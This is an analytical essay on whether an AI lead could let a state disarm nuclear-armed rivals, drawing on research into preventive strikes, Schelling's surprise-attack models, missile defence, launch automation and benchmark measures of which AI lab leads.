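In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically tested possible explanations for why states attack, or seriously consider attacking, other states' nuclear facilities, using every case they could find between 1941 and 2000. They found such cases more likely when the two states had fought before, had different foreign-policy interests, or when the target was highly autocratic. The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, giving a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Another team later reproduced this estimate from the same data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence.

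In the 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the risk of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. Yet Fuhrmann himself reports that the expected military consequences helped restrain the United States from attacking the Chinese and North Korean programmes, and that India held back partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that a frightened government may plan an attack regardless of the consequences, and weigh them only when it has to decide whether to go ahead. Data that include plans as well as attacks could easily obscure this deterrent effect.

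Most attacks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive weapon have come from strong states. Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, finds that preventive conflict over nuclear weapons is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and that two rivals approaching equality is not especially dangerous. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb and falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for countries that never tried to build one. Attacks on the facilities of nuclear-armed states have been very rare. In one case, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin.

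These findings come from few cases, and the list of cases is incomplete. Historians did not document the American deliberations over China until 1988, nearly 25 years later, and more secretive governments may have considered attacks that nobody has discovered. Horschig finds in *Turning a Blind Eye* that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more frequent overall between 1942 and 2023, but the total is small enough that a few attacks could create a trend.

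### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In most of these cases, a state that already had an advantage attacked one that was trying to catch up. A state losing an AI race would instead have to attack the leader, and if the leader were the United States, that would mean attacking the strongest nuclear power. There is no successful precedent for that. Stalin's position in 1945 was the closest parallel, and he chose to catch up. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is the more likely attacker.

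An AI programme is also a different kind of target from Osirak, because a company can keep copies of a trained model in many places. An attack on a data centre might delay the next model but leave the owner able to run the existing one wherever it could find enough chips. AI still has physical weak points, since the largest training runs need big buildings and a great deal of power. A losing state might also steal a model instead of bombing the data centre, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

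Private ownership and civilian use complicate an attack on an AI company but don't rule it out. Osirak was officially civilian, as was the Iranian power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed in the 1980s. But neither served customers around the world. An attack on a leading AI company could damage businesses and public services in neutral countries, and perhaps in the attacker's own. It would also be unclear whether the attacker was at war with the company's government, which might not have directed the work.

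In August 1964, American satellites photographed a test tower at Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, but analysts still got both the date of the test and the type of bomb wrong. Warning signs may be even harder to read with AI, because there may be no test tower to photograph. An attacker might find out only later whether it had hit a serious threat or an ordinary commercial product.

The largest difference between the 1964 case and an AI race is what the rival stands to gain. Robert Johnson could argue against attacking China because the United States would still be far stronger, and able to retaliate, after China had the bomb. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would not have that reassurance, so American restraint in 1964 is weak evidence of what it would do. A short delay might also matter more to such a state. Rowen hoped an attack would delay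 China's programme by two to five years, and Johnson expected China to rebuild it. In an AI race where the lead was only months, a one-year delay could change who wins.

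## If one side could deter perfectly and act without delay, would it already have won?

In 1964, Robert Johnson pointed out that the United States would still be able to retaliate after China had the bomb. If instead one actor could retaliate against everybody and nobody could retaliate against it, that actor might seem to have won without fighting.

Parts of this argument have been published. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* says that a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals, mainly because it could develop and field new weapons faster than they could. The full argument that perfect deterrence leads to victory does not seem to have been published, so the version here is a reconstruction. "The holder" is the actor with the capability.

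1. Perfect deterrence: the holder detects every hostile act and answers it, and nobody can stop the answer.
2. Unlimited speed: the answer lands before the hostile act takes effect.
3. A rival's retaliation is itself a hostile act, so the holder can stop that too.
4. The holder can therefore threaten or attack anyone at no cost.
5. It can get what it wants without fighting, which is a decisive victory.

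The nearest early version of this question comes from Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an article about how hard it would be for the United States to keep a working nuclear deterrent in the 1960s. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, asked in passing what would change if a country had a leakproof air defence. It might then credibly threaten massive retaliation over even minor provocations, since it would be in no danger, and deterring attacks on it would hardly matter. Its freedom of action would come from its defences rather than from deterrence. He thought such a defence was becoming more remote.

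### Answering an attack and stopping one

A country would have perfect deterrence, as step 1 defines it, if its submarines always survived an attack and it always identified the attacker and retaliated. It could still lose all its cities in a war. Its enemies would hold back only because they expected retaliation.

By step 3, however, the holder is stopping hostile acts as well as responding to them. This change happens in step 2, and it does not follow from the ability to punish. A response that lands before an attack takes effect must either intercept the attack, for example by shooting down a missile, or hit a rival that has not yet fired. Interception is the extreme form of deterrence by denial, and hitting the rival first is a pre-emptive attack.

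Step 3 might hold after a limited attack, because the holder could deter retaliation by threatening something worse while the victim still has most of its cities to lose. But as Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy that complies. A state under unprovoked attack has learned that good behaviour did not protect it. If it expects to be destroyed anyway, it gains nothing by holding its fire. To attack such a state safely, the holder could not rely on deterrence and would have to be able to disarm it by destroying or intercepting its weapons.

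The argument is therefore close to circular. Premises strong enough to support step 4 already assume that the rival is disarmed, and step 3 does not follow if "deterrence" keeps its usual meaning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar weakness. It sets the payoff for finishing second at about zero, then concludes that an AGI race has no credible second strike.

The argument can still help show what a holder would need. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. He wanted to show that retaliation was harder than people believed, because a force has to clear all six. A weapon with an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would succeed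 only about a third of the time.

That helps an attacker willing to accept some damage, but the holder in this argument accepts none. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads and the holder has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. To reduce it to 1%, the holder would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani, whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed, regard even a 95% effective first strike as a massive gamble. A holder would do better to look for a single flaw that would disable every weapon at once, such as a weakness in the rival's command system.

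"Perfect deterrence" also has a different meaning in an established theory of that name. In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), the political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour study threats that a state would want to carry out if the time came. They took the word "perfect" from game theory, where players in a perfect equilibrium don't rely on empty threats. A state can have a perfectly credible threat in this sense and still be unable to stop any missiles. Two rivals can both have such threats, and each may be safer as a result.

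### Why the approach is unstable

Two rivals cannot both have the capability in the argument, which combines an unstoppable attack with an unbeatable defence. If nobody can stop A's attacks, then B's defence can be beaten. Both rivals could, however, have the same half of the capability. If both have unstoppable retaliation, the result is mutual assured destruction. If both have leakproof defences, then, as Wohlstetter noted, neither can deter the other, but this hardly matters because a war would do their populations little harm.

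A state would probably not acquire such a capability all at once. IAPS similarly argues that no threshold of superintelligence guarantees supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides. There could therefore be a long period in which one or both sides could probably disarm the other by striking first. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where only the person who shoots first can reasonably hope to survive.

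Schelling had analysed the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other even if both people were rational.

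In his first model, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one side attacks, it gets h and its victim gets −h. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. A side that attacks can expect h(1 − P), while one that waits can expect (1 − P) − hP. Waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − h

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate a 50% chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. If it is worth 90% as much, the limit falls to 10%, and at 99% it falls to 1%. As a state gets better at disarming its rival without suffering damage, a successful surprise attack becomes worth more to it, so even a small suspicion that the rival will attack becomes enough to start a war.

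Schelling had expected a multiplier, with each side's fear adding to the other's, but this model does not have one. Mutual suspicion adds nothing to the original risk below the limit, but above it both sides are certain to attack. An improvement in one side's ability to disarm the other could therefore seem harmless for years and then lead to war.

The model treats both sides alike, but in an AI race only the leader might be getting close to a disarming strike. Schelling's more general formula covers this case by comparing the loss from attacking in error with the loss from failing to attack in error. Suppose the follower would get 1 from peace and 0.2 from attacking a leader that meant no harm, so it loses 0.8 by attacking needlessly. Suppose also that it would get 0 if both attacked and −0.5 if it were attacked while it waited. It should then wait unless it sees more than a 62% chance that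 the leader will attack. If being attacked while it waited would disarm it and give it −5 instead, the threshold falls to 14%, which makes the follower much more likely to attack even though its own weapons are no better.

This danger ends once the leader can stop any attack at any time, because the follower then gains nothing by going first. The risk is therefore greatest shortly before the leader has the full capability. According to the legal and policy site Lawfare, countries in the follower's position are likely to take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

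The leader may not intend to attack. Wohlstetter warned that missiles based close to the Soviet Union would be too vulnerable to retaliate but very useful for a surprise attack. They would make it look as if the United States meant to strike first, even if it didn't, and so would tend to provoke a war.

A state can therefore gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival. In Schelling's model, if a surprise attack by either side works only with probability Q, the limit on P rises to 1 − Qh. If h is 0.9, cutting Q from 1 to one half raises the limit from 10% to 55%. He compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A leader in AI would be reluctant to follow this advice, because the ability to disarm its rivals may be part of why it raced.

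The follower can also protect itself by building more weapons. Schelling gives an example in which a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, its enemy needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An arms race could therefore make both sides safer, if the follower had time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to the fact that missile technology arrived slowly and no single part of it upset the balance. Fast progress in AI might not leave the follower that much time.

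### Fast thinking and slow events

Unlimited speed is an even stronger assumption than perfect deterrence. To respond to a hostile act, a state has to detect it, find out who is responsible, decide what to do, and physically do it. AI mainly speeds up the thinking. If thinking takes 20 minutes of an hour-long response, making it instant still leaves 40 minutes.

Better sensors and faster analysis would help one side detect a coming attack only if its rival's preparations left some trace. In 1958, the United States was proposing "open skies", a plan for each superpower to photograph the other's territory from the air. Wohlstetter objected that cameras cannot show intentions. A missile base may look the same an hour before an attack as on any other day, and photographs of a training flight may not show its final destination.

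A state that wants to act before an attack takes effect must act on weaker evidence. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Ten out of eleven alarms are false. Wohlstetter approved of the American "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers took off at a serious warning but turned back unless they received an order to continue. This gave commanders more time before they had to commit to an attack. No one could reliably recall a missile, so he expected the decision to launch one to take longer.

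It may also be unclear who is responsible. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a third party could provoke a war between two others with an act whose source is unclear. This becomes easier the faster the two respond.

Even with extremely capable AI, people will probably want, or be legally required, to take part in the decision. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes people as a bottleneck that could limit how much the process speeds up. It adds that greater intelligence may never remove the conflicts and tradeoffs in a strategic decision. A government could hand the decision to a machine, but would lose much of its chance to catch a mistake.

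*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an article published alongside a Perry World House report, is mainly about physical limits. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, considers separately what an AGI could gain in war by making better decisions and by making faster ones. Better decisions would not remove risk. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and if they had realised this sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. An AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

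Weisiger expects speed to help more, for instance with drone swarms that overwhelm local defences. But enemies adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and even nets against drones. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly have to replace its equipment, and its factories would limit how fast it could fight. He also expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of the states that have them.

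His argument is weaker on cyberattacks. He writes that an AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from outside networks, but the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant that was not connected to the internet. Stuxnet took a long time to prepare, which suggests how an attacker could come close to unlimited speed. An attacker that hid its code in a rival's systems years earlier can act within seconds. This would be enough for step 2 in some cases, but not against every hostile act.

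Slow physical construction can hurt either side. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first submarine in a new American class, whose construction formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. A holder that designed a perfect missile shield in an afternoon might need a decade to build it. But if AI found a way to track existing submarines, their owner might need just as long to replace them. Fast design and slow construction favour a state that can attack using mostly software and equipment it already has.

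### From power to obedience

Even if the holder has overcome all of this and its rival cannot retaliate, Step 5 still requires the rival to do what it is told, which takes compellence.

A state can give in to deterrence by doing nothing, and it can claim that it never planned to act. To give in to compellence, it has to do something that its own people and its other rivals can see, usually by a deadline. The demand may also be open-ended. If the holder orders its rival to scrap a tenth of its weapons, the rival has to consider whether the holder will demand the rest once the rival is weaker. If it thinks so, it may prefer to resist at the start, because complying would eventually mean losing all its weapons.

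The rival will comply only if it believes that compliance will protect it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Schelling and counts such reassurance among the conditions for effective deterrence. Compellence needs it at least as much. She notes that speed can make a threat of punishment more credible but can undermine reassurance if nobody can halt the punishment in time. Handing decisions to AI can have the same effect. A holder that no longer feared retaliation would also have lost one of its main reasons to keep its promises.

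A defenceless state might obey anyway because refusal would be worse, and this seems likely for small demands. Large demands are harder to enforce. The holder could destroy a rival's data centres without anyone's cooperation, but bombing could not make the rival's engineers run a chip industry well. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite ample military strength. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so he doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win everyday disputes. The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 brought little influence over the Soviet Union, although the United States had few bombs at the time.

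The governments in these cases accepted limits on what they would do. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, and it had to rely on soldiers whose deaths were unpopular at home. A holder with fewer scruples, or with machines that could police a conquered country cheaply, might get much more obedience.

Whether that side has won depends on what it wants. If it wants only to stop anyone else from building a rival AI, it can mostly achieve that by force. If it wants to govern other countries, disarming them is only a first step.

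### A permanent lead and a fading one

At step 4, the holder can attack without losing anything, but it might still have no reason to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* discusses some writers who expect that, beyond a certain point, a leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely or even increase it. Such a leader would be in no hurry, because it could win the same war just as easily in ten years, and its rivals might give way in the meantime.

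A leader that expects to lose its advantage is like the declining state in Powell's model. In that model, if states are patient, a leader whose chance of winning a war would fall from 95% to 50% attacks if the war would destroy less than 31% of all future benefits. If its chance of winning would not fall, it never attacks.

The less a war would destroy, the smaller the decline that makes attacking worthwhile. If a war would destroy only 5%, a fall of just over five percentage points is enough. A holder that could attack while destroying almost nothing would therefore be very dangerous if it thought its advantage was starting to fade, but much less so if it thought the advantage was permanent. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* assumes that the winner's monopoly would last almost forever. If so, most of the pressure to act comes before anyone has won, when each side is tempted to launch an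 unsafe AGI to keep the other from getting there first.

A lead might also last only because the holder keeps enforcing it. If AI research compounds so quickly that nobody can catch up, the holder can leave its rivals alone. If they could catch up within a few years, it would have to keep inspecting, sabotaging or attacking their projects, and each of these actions would carry some risk of war.

The holder may not know which situation it is in. The countermeasures in Ukraine suggest that military advantages tend to fade. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no amount of intelligence can remove the uncertainty about how new technology will perform, and nobody can fully test a disarming strike in advance. Because its lead may fade, the holder has a reason to attack soon, but its untested weapons may fail, which is a reason not to attack at all.

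Schelling described a small-scale version of a fading advantage. A country that receives warning of an attack can put extra bombers in the air, where they are safe, and the enemy may then hold back. But the crews tire and the fuel runs low, so if the enemy waits, the country may be tempted to strike before its bombers have to land. He suggested using the few days before then to negotiate emergency disarmament measures. A leader in AI could likewise use a temporary lead to seek an agreement that would outlast it, though a rival that expected the lead to fade would have a reason to stall.

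## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

The perfect-deterrence argument holds only if the leader can disarm its rivals, the strongest of which have nuclear weapons. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. The attacker could destroy the weapons before the rival fires them, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

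In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" (2025), his chapter in the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make any of these ways of disarming a rival work. He first objects that if people assume AGI may have any power the laws of physics allow, it has an answer to every defence and there is little left to discuss. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. Missile crews that choose their routes at random would likewise give an AI no pattern to learn, though sensors might still detect them.

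### Finding hidden forces

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim about AI's ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, he expects superintelligent AI to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could depend on the same ability.

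A more modest version of the argument, which Winter-Levy accepts, is that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search for truck-mounted missiles. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and AI is good at picking out rare objects in large amounts of data.

Well before the recent progress in AI, some scholars thought nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued this in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), using "counterforce" to mean attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons. Pimpale reports their finding that missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War. More accurate missiles can carry smaller warheads, so he thinks a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order one. According to American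 University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. No state has attempted a disarming strike since, which could mean that the warning was wrong or that leaders were cautious.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the oceans are vast and noisy. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One boat can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose its cities. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that monitoring them would take so many sensors that it would need better batteries and smaller electronics as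 well as better AI.

The country hiding its weapons can also adapt, often cheaply, by building decoys, covering roads with netting or moving its launchers more often. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could help with such deception as well as with the search. An attacker has to combine data from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. According to Fearon's summary, Geist also makes the stronger claim that this problem may be too complex for any computer to solve, because so much of the information is missing. Fearon largely agrees, while Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Results about computational difficulty usually concern the hardest cases, so a country that hides its weapons badly cannot rely on them.

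If AI did make submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them elsewhere. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could use large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might even make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects.

### Disrupting command

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might instead try to block the order to use them. AI could help because it is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence, but thinks attackers are more likely to confuse or delay a rival's warning systems than to take them over. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way AI could help an attacker, and the hardest to assess.

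Nuclear command systems are highly redundant. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib stress that the weapons themselves use old, simple technology and are not networked. Stuxnet showed that systems isolated from networks can still be breached, but an attacker would have to defeat many separate systems at once.

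A cyberattack on communications would leave the weapons intact, which is the larger problem for the attacker. Fearon argues that the effect would be only temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

Silence from a country's leaders may not stop retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

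### Missile defence and the price of weapons

A country defending itself against missiles from another continent has less than half an hour to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit them. Winter-Levy puts the cost of an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it would certainly not stop Russia's. AI could improve the tracking and the identification of warheads, but it would have to learn from data on decoys, which the other side has strong reasons to falsify.

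The strongest recent case that an AI lead could change this is Pimpale's argument about cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defending side goes bankrupt first. If AI took over most of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military equipment expensive, and the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, the state with the AI lead could build interceptors faster than its rival could afford to build missiles. Pimpale expects costs to fall by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and thinks the same savings would make it affordable to search for submarines and mobile launchers on a huge scale.

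His figures do not quite support this conclusion. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. He also describes the accounts of two American rocket companies, in which research, development and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of making and launching the rockets, including materials and physical labour. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment because of its extra paperwork and security rules. He may be right, but these accounts are not evidence of that.

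The argument also depends on a wide gap in AI capability between the two sides. If the rival were only a year behind in AI, its missiles and decoys would soon become cheaper too.

A rival can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles, and better missile defences give it more reason to do so. Russia has been working on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Fearon thinks American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defences contributed to the decision to develop it.

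### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Even a very good attack is likely to leave at least one launcher intact. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of its rival's launchers, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is about 36% if the rival has 20 launchers and about 0.6% if it has 100.

However, failures may not be independent. A software error, a leak that warns the victim, or a trick that fools every sensor could save all the launchers at once. For a given chance of hitting each launcher, shared causes of failure improve the attacker's chance of complete success, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts instead of being spread over many. The table compares three cases in which each launcher has a 95% chance of being hit. In the middle column, there is a 3% chance that a shared flaw spares every launcher, and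 otherwise each launcher has a 2% chance of surviving independently.

| Launchers | All destroyed if failures are independent | All destroyed if some failures are shared | All destroyed if every failure is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 65% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 35% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 95% |

In all three cases, an average of five launchers out of 100 survive. If the strikes fail independently, a few launchers nearly always survive. If the strikes all succeed or fail together, the attacker usually destroys every launcher, but one time in 20 it faces retaliation from the entire force. An attacker therefore has to know how its failures are linked as well as how often they happen.

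It would struggle to learn either. To be 95% confident that an attack fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. It could run those trials only against its own models of the target, and if the models shared a mistake about the real weapons, more trials would not reveal it. Practising against the real target might start the war. Winter-Levy points out that testing malicious code on a rival's command network could look like the opening of an attack. A navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but not destroying them all at once along with every other target.

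In the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whether a first strike is worthwhile depends heavily on these odds. Assuming the attack itself brings no losses, a strike with a 36% chance of success is justified only if the prize is worth at least about 1.8 times the damage from failure. With a 0.6% chance, the prize would have to be worth about 168 times the damage.

Combining the three routes puts an attacker in a better position than any one route would alone. Suppose each launcher holds one warhead and has a 5% chance of surviving the strike, and a missile defence stops four out of five of the surviving warheads. Each launcher then has a 1% chance of getting its warhead through, and the chance that none of 100 launchers succeeds rises from 0.6% without the defence to 37% with it. But if a submarine survives and fires 200 warheads, about 40 will get through the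 same defence.

Whether an attacker must prevent all nuclear retaliation is a political question. Most academic writers think that even a few surviving weapons would make victory meaningless. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, an attacker could consider its AI advantage decisive well before it could be sure of escaping retaliation, and its rival could not know how much damage the attacker would accept.

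### How much time the rival has

Most of these answers assume that the threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast other states can adapt. If the leader is faster, the rival may be vulnerable for a time. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

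The rival might not see the danger coming if the leader's advantage came from software that made better use of data the leader already had. If the advantage instead depended on thousands of satellites and interceptors, the rival could watch them being launched and have years to react. The software case is more worrying, and the leader would also have less evidence that its new ability worked.

The number of launchers also matters. An attack on a small force has fewer chances to fail, so an AI lead might endanger North Korea's deterrent long before it endangered Russia's. A decisive advantage over every nuclear power at once would be much harder to gain.

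### What a lead could win without disarming anyone

An AI leader could still gain a great deal even if its rivals kept their second-strike capability. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks only where the stakes are high enough to make retaliation believable. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' survival. A state with a monopoly on AGI could win proxy wars of this kind, and might start more of them, without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. They think that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For instance, it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

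Fearon expects smaller gains. He accepts that adopting a new technology early can win territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would usually favour defenders once both sides had it, since attackers have to cross open ground. He also expects AI to make both sides less sure of their plans, because neither could rule out that the other had broken into its systems. If the two were roughly equal, this uncertainty would make starting a war a little less attractive.

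Economic strength would not easily overcome a nuclear deterrent either. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, and Winter-Levy estimates that South Korea and the United States together have a thousand times its economic strength. Yet the two countries have had little success coercing it. Fearon explains this by comparing ordinary wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent. He makes an exception for AI that could control what people think on a large scale, which would be "a God-like power", but he considers this fanciful.

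Goldstein and Salib predict more proxy wars without much more nuclear risk. Their prediction depends on both sides agreeing where vital interests begin, and the two sides may not agree about Taiwan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons such as small drones could let armed forces do serious harm without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, which would make the boundary harder to see. A rival might also lose a series of conflicts, none worth a nuclear war, and end up much weaker. At some point it would have to make a stand over an issue that the AI leader considered minor.

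### When a state doubts its own deterrent

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate can make its weapons harder to destroy or quicker to fire. To fire them more quickly, it can adopt launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed. It can also authorize officers in advance to launch without a further order. Goldstein and Salib expect that more states might build "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone kept stopping them. These three measures make a disarming strike less likely to succeed and a launch by mistake more likely.

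Horowitz argues that whether a state automates its nuclear forces depends largely on how confident it already is that they would survive an attack. A confident state can wait, so it gains little from letting a machine speed up the decision. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes may think automation is worth the risk of error. This could explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most important parts of their nuclear system, while Russia has pursued uncrewed nuclear weapons. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might also be more tempted to automate.

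Horowitz presents this as theory because there is not yet enough evidence to test it. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines to officers who might disobey, which would also explain his examples. Russia's interest in automation could come from either motive or both.

The risk of error is easier to document. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system doing this job would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. People may also trust it too much. In an experiment that Horowitz describes, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They overlooked problems that the aid missed and followed its advice even when they had sound evidence that it was wrong.

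A promise to keep a person involved in launch decisions may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but Kimball objects that there is no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold anyone to account. Automation could also help if it gave leaders earlier warning and more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest in a technology's early years, when people trust it more than they should.

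A weak state under threat may even want its rivals to know that it has automated its response, because this could deter an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible, because people have less control over whether the threats are carried out.

An AI lead can be dangerous even if the leader cannot disarm its rival, because governments act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the Perry World House collection. A state that wrongly thinks its submarines can be detected has the same reasons to put its missiles on alert or attack the leader's AI projects as it would if they could be. Pimpale expects states to start building more weapons and shortening their decision times before anyone has finished the systems he describes.

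If a rival wrongly feared that the leader could find its submarines, the leader would find it hard to correct that fear, because proving otherwise would reveal how well its sensors worked. The leader can at least avoid making the fear worse, and Lalwani advises governments to be careful when they talk about being first to a wonder weapon.

False confidence is dangerous too. A leader that trusted its AI too much might believe that an incomplete list of targets was complete. A rival that wrongly felt safe would have no reason to build decoys or move its launchers, and might leave itself open to an attack that those measures would have prevented.

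## How sure can anyone now be about who will win?

In the bargaining example, a rival's choice between peace and war depended on π, the leader's chance of winning the race. Nobody can measure π directly, but by December 2026 researchers had many measurements of how well AI models do on tests and how many chips each side has. These show more clearly which country is ahead than which company is.

### Companies and countries

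Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the leading model had changed 17 times. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. Some of these changes may be companies replacing their own models.

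Who leads also depends on the test. The scores in the table come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, overall | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering only | Claude Fable 5.1, 167 | GPT-6 Astra, 164 |
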